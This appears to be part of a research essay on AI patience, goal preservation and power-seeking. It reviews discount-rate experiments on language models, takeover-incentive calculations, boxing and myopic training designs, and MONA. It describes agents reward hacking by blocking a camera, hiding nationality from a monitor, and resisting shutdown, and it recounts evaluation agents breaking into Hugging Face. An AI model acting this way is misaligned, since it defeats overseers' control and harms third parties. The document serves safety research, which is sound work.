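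The critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that the wall won't be blue unless she keeps wanting it. Keeping the goal is therefore one of the means she needs. Southan and colleagues had already considered this objection. They accept that an agent normally shouldn't deprive itself of means it will need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent will no longer have the goal by the time it fails to achieve it.

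Whether this exception is justified depends on what it means to have a goal. In the discussion of the paper, one commenter distinguished two kinds of agent. The first judges every future outcome by the goal it has today, so it will protect that goal, because a version of itself that wanted cakes would make too few paperclips. The second judges each outcome by whatever goal it will have at the time. It wouldn't protect its goal, but it would have a strange incentive to adopt one that is trivially easy to satisfy. Southan replied that the argument depends only on the claim that an abandoned goal can no longer count as unfulfilled, not on what satisfies an agent most. Another commenter objected that an agent indifferent to whether something will happen doesn't really have it as a goal.

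Some critics thought that the argument applied only to extremely short-sighted agents. They argued that an agent planning just two steps ahead would have a reason to keep its goal, since losing it at the first step could lead to a bad choice at the second. Southan answered that how far ahead an agent looks is irrelevant, because the paper is about what rationality requires, not what agents will do. He agreed that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that an AI might preserve its goals for other reasons.

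Much of the ordinary forecast still holds. An agent that judges the future by its present goal has a reason to protect that goal, whether or not failing to do so would be irrational. But a forecaster can't infer from an agent's intelligence alone that its goal will last a century. The forecaster also needs to know how the agent evaluates a future in which it wants something else, and whether it can control how its goals develop.

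For an agent that does judge the future by its present goal, the risk of losing that goal works like a hazard rate. Suppose the agent with machines has 10% growth, a deadline of 100 years, no time preference, and a 1% chance each year that its goal will change permanently. It should still expand until about year 89, about half a year less than if its goal were secure. But it has only a 41% chance of reaching that date with its goal intact, and otherwise it will have thousands of machines and use them for a different goal.

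The agent can expect about 31,000 units under this plan, compared with 81,000 if its goal could not change. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 60% of its starting resources to keep its goal from changing. An agent with the same discount and growth rates would have no reason to spend anything on this if it judged each future by the goal it would have then.

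## Estimating how patient present AI systems are

To forecast when an AI system would switch from expansion to production, we need to know how much it values later results. Researchers have begun to ask language models to choose between sooner and later rewards. They also measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. Neither measurement shows what a model would do with resources of its own. The direct test is whether a system gives up output now to gain resources that it will use later, and there is much less evidence about that.

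### Why long tasks don't require patience

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

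A model can complete a task that takes a person 16 hours without being patient. Someone else chose the task, the model may finish it much faster than a person would, and it had no option to take a smaller reward sooner. A paperclip maker with this ability might be able to build a machine that takes a person two working days to build, and still prefer to make one paperclip immediately. A patient agent can also have a short time horizon if it cares about the distant future but lacks the skill to plan for it.

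The time horizon does limit which plans an agent can carry out. If expansion required five such tasks in a row, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the plan would succeed about 3% of the time. A patient agent that knew this might produce at once because it expected the expansion to fail.

### Asking models about money

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. For example, a model that is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in three years gives money three years away half the weight of money now. Repeating this calculation for every delay produces a discount curve.

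The discount curve for OpenAI's GPT-4o was close to a hyperbola, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows, and an exponential curve fitted it poorly. Hyperbolas also fitted the curves of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future.

The shape of the curve isn't enough to support that conclusion. An agent that weights a reward t years away by 1/(1 + t) is hyperbolic, but it gives a reward five years away only 17% of the weight of an immediate one. An exponential agent that discounts at 5% a year gives it 78%. The hyperbolic agent gives more weight than the exponential one only to rewards more than about 90 years away, and the experiment only covered delays of up to five years.

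A hyperbolic curve doesn't show that a model would abandon its plans either. The models compared all the payments from a single starting date and weren't asked to choose again as the dates approached. A consistent agent that was unsure how dangerous its situation was could also give the same answers. The main analysis left out models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve, so we can't use it to estimate how common hyperbolic curves are.

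### Sixteen models and their implied interest rates

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models with smaller sums and finer steps. They told each model that it was choosing for a user between $100 now and a larger amount in one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year delay, the later amount rose from $101 to $120 in $1 steps. They repeated each question 20 times and reversed the order of the options in half the repetitions.

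They then found the annual interest rate that best matched each model's choices. A perfectly consistent model would always take the $100 when the later payment was below some amount, and always wait when it was above. The reliability score measures how closely a model's choices follow this pattern, with 1 being a perfect match. Because the options were presented in both orders, a model that always picked the first one would score 0.5, so 0.75 is only halfway between that and perfect consistency.

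The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | All delays | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 0.91 |
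| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% | 0.84 |

Across all delays, the 16 models' discount rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate was 6.8%, which means it would accept about $107 in a year or $140 in five years in place of $100 now. All but one of the models had a reliability of at least 0.80, and newer models tended to be more consistent.

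If these were the models' own discount rates, they would greatly affect the switching date. With 10% growth and a deadline of 100 years, the agent whose machines can build more machines or make paperclips should switch to making paperclips in year 87 at GPT-5 mini's rate and in year 83 at Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. At the rates of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 3 Pro Preview, it should make paperclips from the first day.

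GPT-4o's discount rates fall as the delay grows, as they would under hyperbolic discounting, but Fish and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation that also fits, a fixed cost of waiting. An agent that discounted at 6% and wanted an extra 50 cents for waiting at all would appear to discount at 12% over a month, 7% over six months and about 6% over five years, which is close to what GPT-4o did. Apart from the 50 cents, such an agent would not grow more impatient as a large reward came near.

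The one-month delay gave the highest rate for nine of the 16 models, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet had its highest rate at five years, and OpenAI's o4-mini had its lowest at one month.

### A default that instructions can replace

In a further test, Fish and colleagues told the models which interest rate the user wanted them to apply, from 1% to 20%. The 15 models chose correctly at least 94% of the time. The rates in the table are therefore defaults for when nobody has told a model how patient to be. An operator can apparently get patient or impatient choices about money with one sentence of instruction.

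The models' default choices may be financial advice, since choices about money can depend on the interest rate rather than the chooser's patience. Most of the implied discount rates lie between about 4% and 8%, which a sensible adviser might assume for an ordinary saver. The models may be estimating what money is worth to the user, which a model could do well without any time preference of its own.

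One of Gemini 3 Pro Preview's explanations supports this reading. In one trial out of 20, it chose $100 now over $105 in a month. Its stated reasons were that the user might need the cash in an emergency, that the payer might default or the user might forget to collect, and that $5 wasn't worth the trouble of waiting. None of these is pure time preference. An observer who recorded only the choice would have attributed it entirely to impatience, though the model's explanation may not describe what produced the choice.

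### Less impatient than people

A third experiment compares models with humans. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models Kris Kirby's standard psychological questionnaire, which has 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. The answers yield a hyperbolic discount rate k, which gives a reward d days away the weight 1/(1 + kd). The human comparison group had a k of about 0.013, and the models' k values were three to eight times lower.

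At a k of 0.013, a person would want about $334 in 180 days in place of $100 today. The models' values correspond to between $129 and $178. This is patient by human standards, but models given the six-month questions of Fish and colleagues accepted even less, between $102 and $106. The experiments differ in both models and questions, so we can't say how much of the gap comes from each. The gap is still a reason not to quote any one figure as "the" discount rate of language models.

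Models' answers also changed when they wrote out their reasoning before choosing, though not always in the same direction. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) favoured immediate rewards more strongly, while an 8-billion-parameter version became more patient.

A model might also answer as it does because it learned from human writing. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked models from four developers classic psychological questions. On questions about preferences, more advanced and larger models answered more like people, even where human answers contradict standard theories of rational choice. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six such questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one. On questions about probabilities and forecasts, more advanced and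 larger models instead gave more rational answers.

Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback explains part of the first trend. It could also explain why hyperbolas fit larger models better, since people tend to discount hyperbolically too. But if models were simply copying people, they should be as impatient as people, and on the Kirby questionnaire they weren't. They may be combining several kinds of human writing, including textbooks that explain how to compare a payment now with one later.

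A model's answers can be informative even if they imitate human choices, because the model might go on imitating those choices when it controls real resources. But the imitation may be specific to the setting. A model that has read many discussions of whether to take $100 now or $110 in a year may have learned how people answer that question, and learned something quite different about how long a company should reinvest its profits.

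### When choosing later isn't patience

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models choose correctly when waiting is pointless. Their 960 investment questions offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Some set a deadline of one to five years for the investment to pay off. Only the six-month option could meet that deadline, so a sensible agent should choose it however patient it is.

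The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model studied most closely chose the ten-year option between 47% and 53% of the time. Its choice depended on the order in which the options appeared and hardly at all on the size of the reward, so it wasn't weighing the options and finding them nearly equal. When the question gave no deadline, the same model had a preference that persisted when the order was reversed. A model can therefore seem to have a clear time preference in simple questions but lose it when a question requires planning.

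Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, such as the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, were 95% to 100% accurate in choosing the option that could pay before the deadline. The smaller Claude models did this with a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines. Counting every choice of the ten-year option as patience would have made some of the least competent models look very farsighted.

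In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) varied both the delay and the extra payment for waiting, and estimated how large the payment had to be before a model would wait. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasoned before answering, the required payment fell as the delay grew. No ordinary form of discounting predicts this. Neither does a lack of time preference, which would make the required payment the same at every delay. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the required payment rose with the delay, as expected, although short delays had little effect.

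Tak and colleagues argue that models that don't reason before answering often fail basic tests of consistent preference, and shouldn't be used to estimate preferences at all. This warning seems justified for small models, but the high reliability scores in *EconEvals* suggest that it is too strong for leading models choosing between two sums of money. *EconEvals* tested the Claude models with extended reasoning switched off, and most of them were still consistent. However, it asked each model to explain its choice in the answer, which may have had some of the same benefit.

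### Changing a model's preference from inside

If a model has something like a time preference, researchers may be able to find it in the model's internal activity. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for it in the 4-billion-parameter model. The model processes text in a series of layers, and several methods pointed to the same group of middle and later layers. The researchers could tell from the activity in one of these layers, with about 99% accuracy, whether the text concerned a short-term or a long-term option.

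They then added a pattern associated with long-term thinking to the model's activity while it answered. At the most effective setting, this multiplied the model's odds of favouring a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Reversing the pattern pushed the model towards short-term answers. When it wrote freely, its text shifted between dealing with immediate problems and planning strategically. Stronger interventions made its writing worse.

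The best layers for changing the choice came several layers before the best one for reading it, so a time horizon doesn't necessarily have the most influence where researchers can detect it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the evidence on steering suggestive, and it comes from one small model. The same model failed the deadline test, so the intervention shifted its tendency to favour long-term answers but didn't give it a coherent plan.

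### Waiting for a second marshmallow

The choices described so far each required a single answer, but Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, had a model choose repeatedly. They adapted the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, the researchers told the model that another minute had passed, and it had to reply that it would either wait or eat the marshmallow. Eating earned one point and ended the run, while waiting to the end earned two.

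Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite waited to the end in 75.9% of 19,200 runs of this experiment. It ate at the first opportunity in 12.5%, and waited at first but ate later in the remaining 11.6%.

At the start, an agent with a constant discount factor should wait if 2γ²⁰ is greater than 1, which requires a γ of at least 0.966 a minute. If it waits for the first minute, it has even more reason to keep waiting, because the second marshmallow is now closer. The same is true of any agent, including a hyperbolic one, whose weight on a reward depends only on the delay and rises as the delay gets shorter. Such agents should either eat the first marshmallow immediately or wait until the second arrives. The runs in which the model waited and then gave in must have another cause, such as randomness in its answers or the influence of the other agents.

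The rewards never changed, but the model's behavior depended heavily on the role the researchers assigned it. Some instructions told the model that it was a child, an adult or an elderly person, and some told it that it craved sweets. In any given minute, the odds of eating were about 66 times as high for a model in the role of a child as for one in the role of an adult. The odds for a model with a neutral attitude to sweets were 3% of those for one that craved them. When the researchers removed the instructions about age and sweets, nearly every run lasted to the end.

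Other conditions had smaller effects. Showing the model what other agents had done made it somewhat more likely to eat. Requiring it to ask itself a question before each decision did too, although the researchers had expected this to help.

In *EconEvals*, by contrast, adding one of 36 personal names to the question barely changed the implied interest rates, which shows that the answers are stable when irrelevant wording changes. Telling a model to be a child who craves sweets, however, gives it a reason to eat, so a model that eats is following the instruction. The 75.9% is an average that depends on which roles the researchers chose.

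The experiment also can't measure how the model treats time. The minutes between its decisions passed only in the text, and it had no use for either marshmallow. *EconEvals* and *Utility Engineering* have the same weakness, since no model received any of the dollars. With people, researchers can check answers to hypothetical questions by paying out some of the choices for real. It isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a model, unless it has a goal of its own that the payment would serve.

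### From stated choices to investment

A model might state a preference and then act on a different one. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and checked whether each model named the option it had ranked highest in earlier comparisons. The largest models did so a little over 60% of the time. This is good evidence that the rankings are meaningful, but they still fail to predict a large share of free choices.

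The researchers also tested whether models value things as means to an end. In 20 small scenarios, one starting position led to a good outcome with a high probability, say 70%, and another with a low one, say 20%. Larger models' ratings of the starting positions were closer to those of an agent that cared only about the outcomes. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones. An agent that expands before producing has to value resources as means, so the result suggests that large models have one of the abilities it needs. The scenarios included no penalty for waiting, so the test doesn't measure how much output a model would give up to reach the better position.

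Some of the *EconEvals* business simulations come closer. In one, a model has 100 attempts to find the best set of equipment to buy within a budget. It doesn't know how useful each product is and has to learn by trying different plans, so each new plan is an investment in information. More recent reasoning models tried a larger share of new plans than older models, but this didn't reliably lead to better scores.

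The researchers wondered whether an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, tried so few distinct plans because it expected the simulation to end soon. Telling it that it had 100 attempts didn't consistently help. At medium difficulty, the share of distinct plans fell from 46% to 26%. In another version they added that only its best plan would count, and the share was still only 29%. Failed experiments carried no penalty in that version, so impatience can't explain much of this, and the model was probably just bad at searching.

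### What a simulated business could measure

Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced in 2025, has a model run a vending machine business over a long simulation and scores it on profit. The model has to buy stock before it can sell anything, so the simulation includes investment decisions. But the score depends on both patience and skill at ordering, pricing and keeping track of the business. Fish and colleagues point out that researchers can't calculate the most profitable action at each step, as they can in the simpler pricing simulation in *EconEvals*. Researchers therefore can't tell from a low profit whether a model invested too little or invested badly.

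The instructions cause a second difficulty. A model told to earn as much as possible by the end should reinvest early and stop near the end, even if it would not otherwise prefer to. Doing this well shows that it can carry out a patient plan for someone else. To measure the model's own default, the instructions would have to define what counts as output without specifying how much early output matters compared with late output.

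A cleaner simulation could let the model either reinvest its profits or withdraw them permanently, and count only withdrawals as output. But the date the model started withdrawing would be a poor measure of its patience. As with the paperclip maker's machines, most changes in the discount rate would move that date only slightly, and a small planning error could easily hide the shift.

A better method would be to repeat the simulation with different growth rates and find the lowest rate at which the model invests at all. Over 100 days, an agent that doesn't discount should start by expanding whenever growth exceeds 1% a day, while one that discounts at 5% a day should do so only when growth exceeds about 5%. Researchers could first give the model an explicit discount rate and check that it makes the right choices, as Fish and colleagues did with interest rates. If it failed that test, its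 behavior without an explicit rate would be weak evidence of its preferences.

### Tests for instrumental behavior

Other researchers look for the behavior that instrumental convergence predicts. InstrumentalEval is a benchmark of 76 tasks in six groups: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behavior, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. A second model reads each response and judges whether it contains this kind of reasoning.

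Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used it to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through the later stages of its training. After the model had learned to copy example answers, 25.0% of its responses counted as instrumental. This rose to 38.2% after it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check, for example in mathematics. The figure reached 46.1% early in that stage but had fallen to 11.8% by the end.

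The model eventually became less inclined to seek power as developers trained it longer to achieve results, though one might expect the opposite. Between the first measurement and the last, it stopped giving instrumental responses on 13 tasks and began giving them on three. The rate of such responses also fell in a 32-billion-parameter version, from 35.5% to 22.4%. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this kind of training narrows a model's behavior toward whatever earns the reward, without creating a general pressure to seek power.

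The exact percentages are less certain than the decline. With 76 tasks, one changed verdict moves the rate by 1.3 percentage points. A second judge agreed with the first on only about 69% of verdicts on average, and on 55% at the peak. The researchers also cut off responses at 1,024 tokens, or somewhat under 800 words. A model that had learned to reason longer might not have reached its conclusion by then, which could lower its score.

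Even a perfectly accurate score wouldn't measure patience. The benchmark records what a model writes about a described situation, which, as Alparslan and colleagues note, doesn't establish that the model has a corresponding goal. None of the benchmark's six groups involves giving up output now for more later. An impatient agent would also resist a shutdown that came before it could finish what it was doing, and a patient one might accept shutdown if it expected a successor to continue its work.

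In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's independent investigation, published that August, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation would score them. The agents spent effort gaining access before using it, but what they sought would help with their task, so even an agent that cared about nothing beyond the evaluation could have had a reason to take part. There would be evidence of a longer horizon if an agent accepted a lower score in order to keep its access or gather resources the task didn't need.

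## Giving an AI a short horizon, and how that can fail

If impatient agents have little reason to build up power, developers might make an AI safer by making it impatient. A contributor to an online discussion proposed doing this with prototypes. Suppose a paperclip maximizer could begin taking over the world with a ten-minute phone call, but would need six months to finish. If the value it places on a future paperclip halves quickly enough with delay, everything it would gain from the takeover is worth less to it than the few paperclips it could make during the call. The contributor suggested starting with a very short half-life and lengthening it as people became more confident that the AI was safe.

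### How short the horizon has to be

Suppose the value of a paperclip halves every H days, and taking over would multiply the agent's output by M after a delay of D days. The agent values the takeover at M × 2^(−D/H), compared with 1 for carrying on as before. It should therefore refuse if

D > H × log₂ M.

By the proposal's estimate, controlling the Earth would let the agent make about 10³⁰ times as many paperclips. Because 10³⁰ is roughly 2¹⁰⁰, the agent will refuse any takeover that lasts more than 100 half-lives of its discounting. Ruling out a six-month takeover therefore requires a half-life below 1.8 days. Such an agent's effective horizon, usually defined as one divided by the discount rate, is less than three days, yet it could still pursue a plan lasting almost six months if the prize were large enough.

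Every tenfold increase in the payoff makes the agent willing to wait another 3.3 half-lives. An agent with an unlimited goal might therefore act on remote possibilities. If it saw a one-in-a-million chance of multiplying its output by 10⁶⁰, it would accept a delay of 179 half-lives. Putting a ceiling on the goal limits the delay. An agent with no use for more than ten times its present output would wait at most 3.3 half-lives, or about six days.

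A sharp cutoff doesn't depend so heavily on the size of the prize. Say the agent counts only paperclips made in the next L months. Gaining power takes A months, during which it makes none, and afterwards it makes M times as many a month as before. Gaining power is worthwhile only if M(L − A) is greater than L, which means

L > A × M/(M − 1).

If gaining power takes six months and raises output tenfold, an agent produces more by gaining power first only if its horizon L exceeds 6.7 months. It needs about three weeks at the higher rate to make up for the output lost in the first six months. To remove the incentive to gain power, developers have to keep the horizon shorter than the time needed to gain it and recover the lost output.

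Both calculations assume that the agent must give up output to gain power. If the first step towards power doesn't reduce output, impatience gives the agent no reason to avoid it. Some actions increase both. For example, a factory that seizes its neighbour's wire can make more paperclips immediately and also becomes more powerful. An agent that never looks even a day ahead could expand rapidly through a series of such actions, each chosen for its immediate yield.

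### Why a fixed horizon protects less as systems get faster

The table shows the half-life needed to deter takeovers of different lengths, again for a prize of 10³⁰. The last column gives the value an agent with that half-life places on output eight hours away, compared with output now.

| Fastest possible takeover | Half-life must be below | Value of output eight hours away |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 days | 88% |
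| 1 month | 7.3 hours | 47% |
| 1 week | 1.7 hours | 4% |
| 1 day | 14 minutes | About a ten-billionth |

Suppose developers choose a half-life of 1.8 days because they believe a takeover would last six months. If a later version could do it in one month, the delay would reduce the value of the prize by a factor of only about 100,000, which is negligible beside 10³⁰, so the same half-life would no longer deter it. Developers would have to shorten the half-life each time the agent became faster. Once a takeover could be finished in a day, a half-life short enough to deter it would also make the agent care almost nothing about finishing a day's work.

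Developers could instead count the horizon in steps. A thousand steps last about 17 hours at one step a minute but under two minutes at ten steps a second, so the horizon gets shorter in real time as the system speeds up. It does not protect against a system that achieves more with each step, for instance by starting a thousand copies of itself with one command.

### Why short-sighted training may not produce a short-sighted system

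A modern AI system's goals emerge from training, so developers can't write a half-life into them directly. They can lower the discount factor used in training, so that an action is reinforced mainly by the rewards that soon follow it. They can also divide training into episodes and ignore an action's effects on later episodes. These choices determine how training changes the system, but they may not produce one that cares only about the near future, which the proposal requires.

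*Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes "reward", which the training environment gives a system, from "utility", which the system is trying to maximize. Short-sighted training might produce short-sighted goals, but it doesn't guarantee them. Suppose developers train a system on ten-minute jobs and reward it for each paperclip it makes. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible within ten minutes will do well. So will one that wants as many as possible over all time, if it can do nothing more useful for that goal during the job than make paperclips. Both earn the same rewards, so training doesn't favour either, but they would behave very differently once they had a chance to invest.

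Developers can try to tell a short-sighted system from one with long-term goals by offering a choice in which immediate and later rewards conflict. In an example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing a button earns one point in this episode and loses ten in the next. An agent should press it only if its discount factor per episode is below 0.1. Training that scores each episode separately rewards pressing, so it tends to change a system that refrains. But a system with long-term goals might understand this and press the button to avoid being changed, which would make it look short-sighted.

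### When supposedly short-sighted learners invest

Training can also produce an agent that is less short-sighted than its discount factor suggests. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners with a discount factor of zero would give up immediate reward for later reward. At each step, a learner could cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point immediately and raised it by a full point on the next step. A learner with a discount factor above 0.5 should therefore cooperate, and one with a factor of zero should always defect.

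Simple learners did defect, but the results changed under population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still adjusted only to its current reward. However, learners that happened to cooperate tended to have higher scores when the method compared them, so it copied them. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons made cooperation more common.

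Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of the reward from each action, sometimes cooperated even without this selection. A learner that usually repeats its last action mostly sees cooperation earn zero, because it has usually just cooperated, and defection earn minus half a point, because it has usually just defected. It can therefore estimate that cooperation is about as good as defection. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. In the discussion *Non-myopia stories*, one commenter said that, as far as they knew, nobody had shown such behavior without an outer layer of training like the one that selects among learners. Another replied with this example.

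Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy. They moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner collected the benefit of each sacrifice. In the small tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the simple learners, although it stayed as high as 20% in one setting. The remedy didn't work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made predictions of readers' clicks more accurate and had also made readers' interests change faster and further.

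The cooperating learners were far simpler than language models, so the experiment doesn't show how often language models would do the same. But it does reveal a risk that a low discount factor does not remove. A company that keeps whichever model versions perform best over several months is also selecting for results over months, however short the training episodes are.

### A sealed room in place of a short deadline

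Another approach is to make power useless for earning reward, however long the episode lasts. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes such a design, called BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence).

A computer runs the AI in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, the AI prints text on a screen and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the AI receives zero for any remaining steps. The AI chooses its actions to maximize reward in the current episode only. Anything it caused outside would happen after those rewards were final, so gaining power outside the room would not increase them. It might try to impress the operator with a research plan, but it gains nothing if the operator later leaves and buys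 it more computers.

The AI learns partly from a human mentor, who sometimes chooses its actions for a whole episode. It calls on the mentor more often when it expects to learn more, and less often as time passes. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, assuming that the true environment and the mentor's way of acting are among the possibilities it considers. The design can't be built as described, because this assumption would require the AI to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

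The safety argument also requires the AI to have the right beliefs about its reward. It might believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding, which someone outside could still change after the episode. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits the evidence as well as the truth does.

To make the AI reject such hypotheses, the design penalizes any that need a lot of working memory to predict an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a hypothesis's initial weight by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, needing 100 more units reduces the weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Cohen and colleagues assume that any sufficiently accurate hypothesis in which the AI affects its reward through outside events needs more memory than the truth, because it must track the outside world as well as the room. With a severe enough penalty, the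 AI almost certainly settles on beliefs that give it no reason to seek outside power.

The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that, among programs with above-median scores on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. This shows that the assumption can be tested, but it is weak evidence about what a general AI would believe. The proof also covers only what happens eventually. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), says that no other single algorithm had such a result. But it offers only informal arguments about the period before the result applies, when an AI could do a lot of harm.

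### Foresight from an overseer

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, a method that works with current language models. It addresses reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward through behavior its designers don't want, and in particular hacks that take several steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to a high total reward over the whole episode. If an early step makes a later trick possible, the reward from the trick also reinforces the early step. MONA reinforces each action only according to

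immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how useful an action will be later, made without seeing what the action leads to. The system can therefore learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer thinks are useful. If an overseer approved of building machines for 90 years before making any paperclips, a MONA system could learn to do that. When it switched to production would depend on the overseer's patience.

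Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments:

- **Writing tests, then code.** A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but so simple that poor code could pass. It earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on separate, high-quality tests.
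- **Reviewing loan applications.** The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. The correct answer matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time. Under ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances more favourably than an English teacher's identical ones. The monitor did not notice. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.
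- **Pushing boxes past a camera.** An agent on a small grid earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. By blocking the camera, the agent could score twice. The second point was worth up to 100 extra steps, and an episode lasted at most 50, so blocking paid whenever the agent could manage it. An ordinary learner blocked the camera, and a MONA learner pushed in one box.

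In the first two environments, both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from whether later rewards could reinforce earlier steps. In the programming task, the researchers confirmed that the MONA model tried the hack during training but did not learn to repeat it. Both environments had only two steps, however, and the researchers told the programming model to write bad code at first so that training had something to improve. The box-pushing task was longer but far simpler. Hacking returned in that task as the researchers extended the learner's horizon, although a somewhat longer horizon could make up for inaccurate approval.

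### Where approval fails

MONA's protection disappears if approval depends on results. In one loan experiment, the overseer let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and based approval on how well the copy did. The model being trained learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the copy responded to it. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of methods, from an overseer who asks whether an action would help with their own plan to one who waits for the real outcome, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Asking a prediction market can fail less obviously, because traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, leading the overseer to approve the trick without noticing it.

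*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined what happens when a trained model supplies the approval. In the original researchers' released data for the box-pushing task, ordinary learners blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs and MONA learners never did. In Heath's best run with learned approval, the agent also never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for MONA with perfect approval. The absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval prevents it, since an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, while the original researchers used about a million, so longer training might have produced either a useful agent or one that cheats.

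Even good approval doesn't prevent a hack that fits into one step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Developers therefore have to make steps small enough to judge, and smaller than any single action that could cause unacceptable harm. Farquhar and colleagues say this could severely restrict a strongly superhuman system. They also point out that MONA leaves a system with a reason to mislead its overseer about whether an action is useful. Goals acquired elsewhere in training, they add, could still lead to hacks that MONA doesn't reward.

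MONA also lowers performance. If the approval were perfect, the system could learn the best possible plan. If the approval matched an expert's expectations of how things would go under the expert's own policy, the system would do at least as well as that expert. But it is unlikely to learn good strategies that the overseer can't understand. When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go, it played a brilliant move that top players first took for a blunder, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA for the systems of the time, and to rely on better monitoring for as long as people could detect and correct reward hacking.

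### Should we expect long-term goals anyway?

People want AI systems that can run projects lasting months. Training directly encourages systems to consider the long term when it rewards the results of such projects. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that systems with broad, unintended goals would probably acquire resources, copy themselves and avoid shutdown. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith considers whether even research on making AI safe will push developers toward systems with long-term goals.

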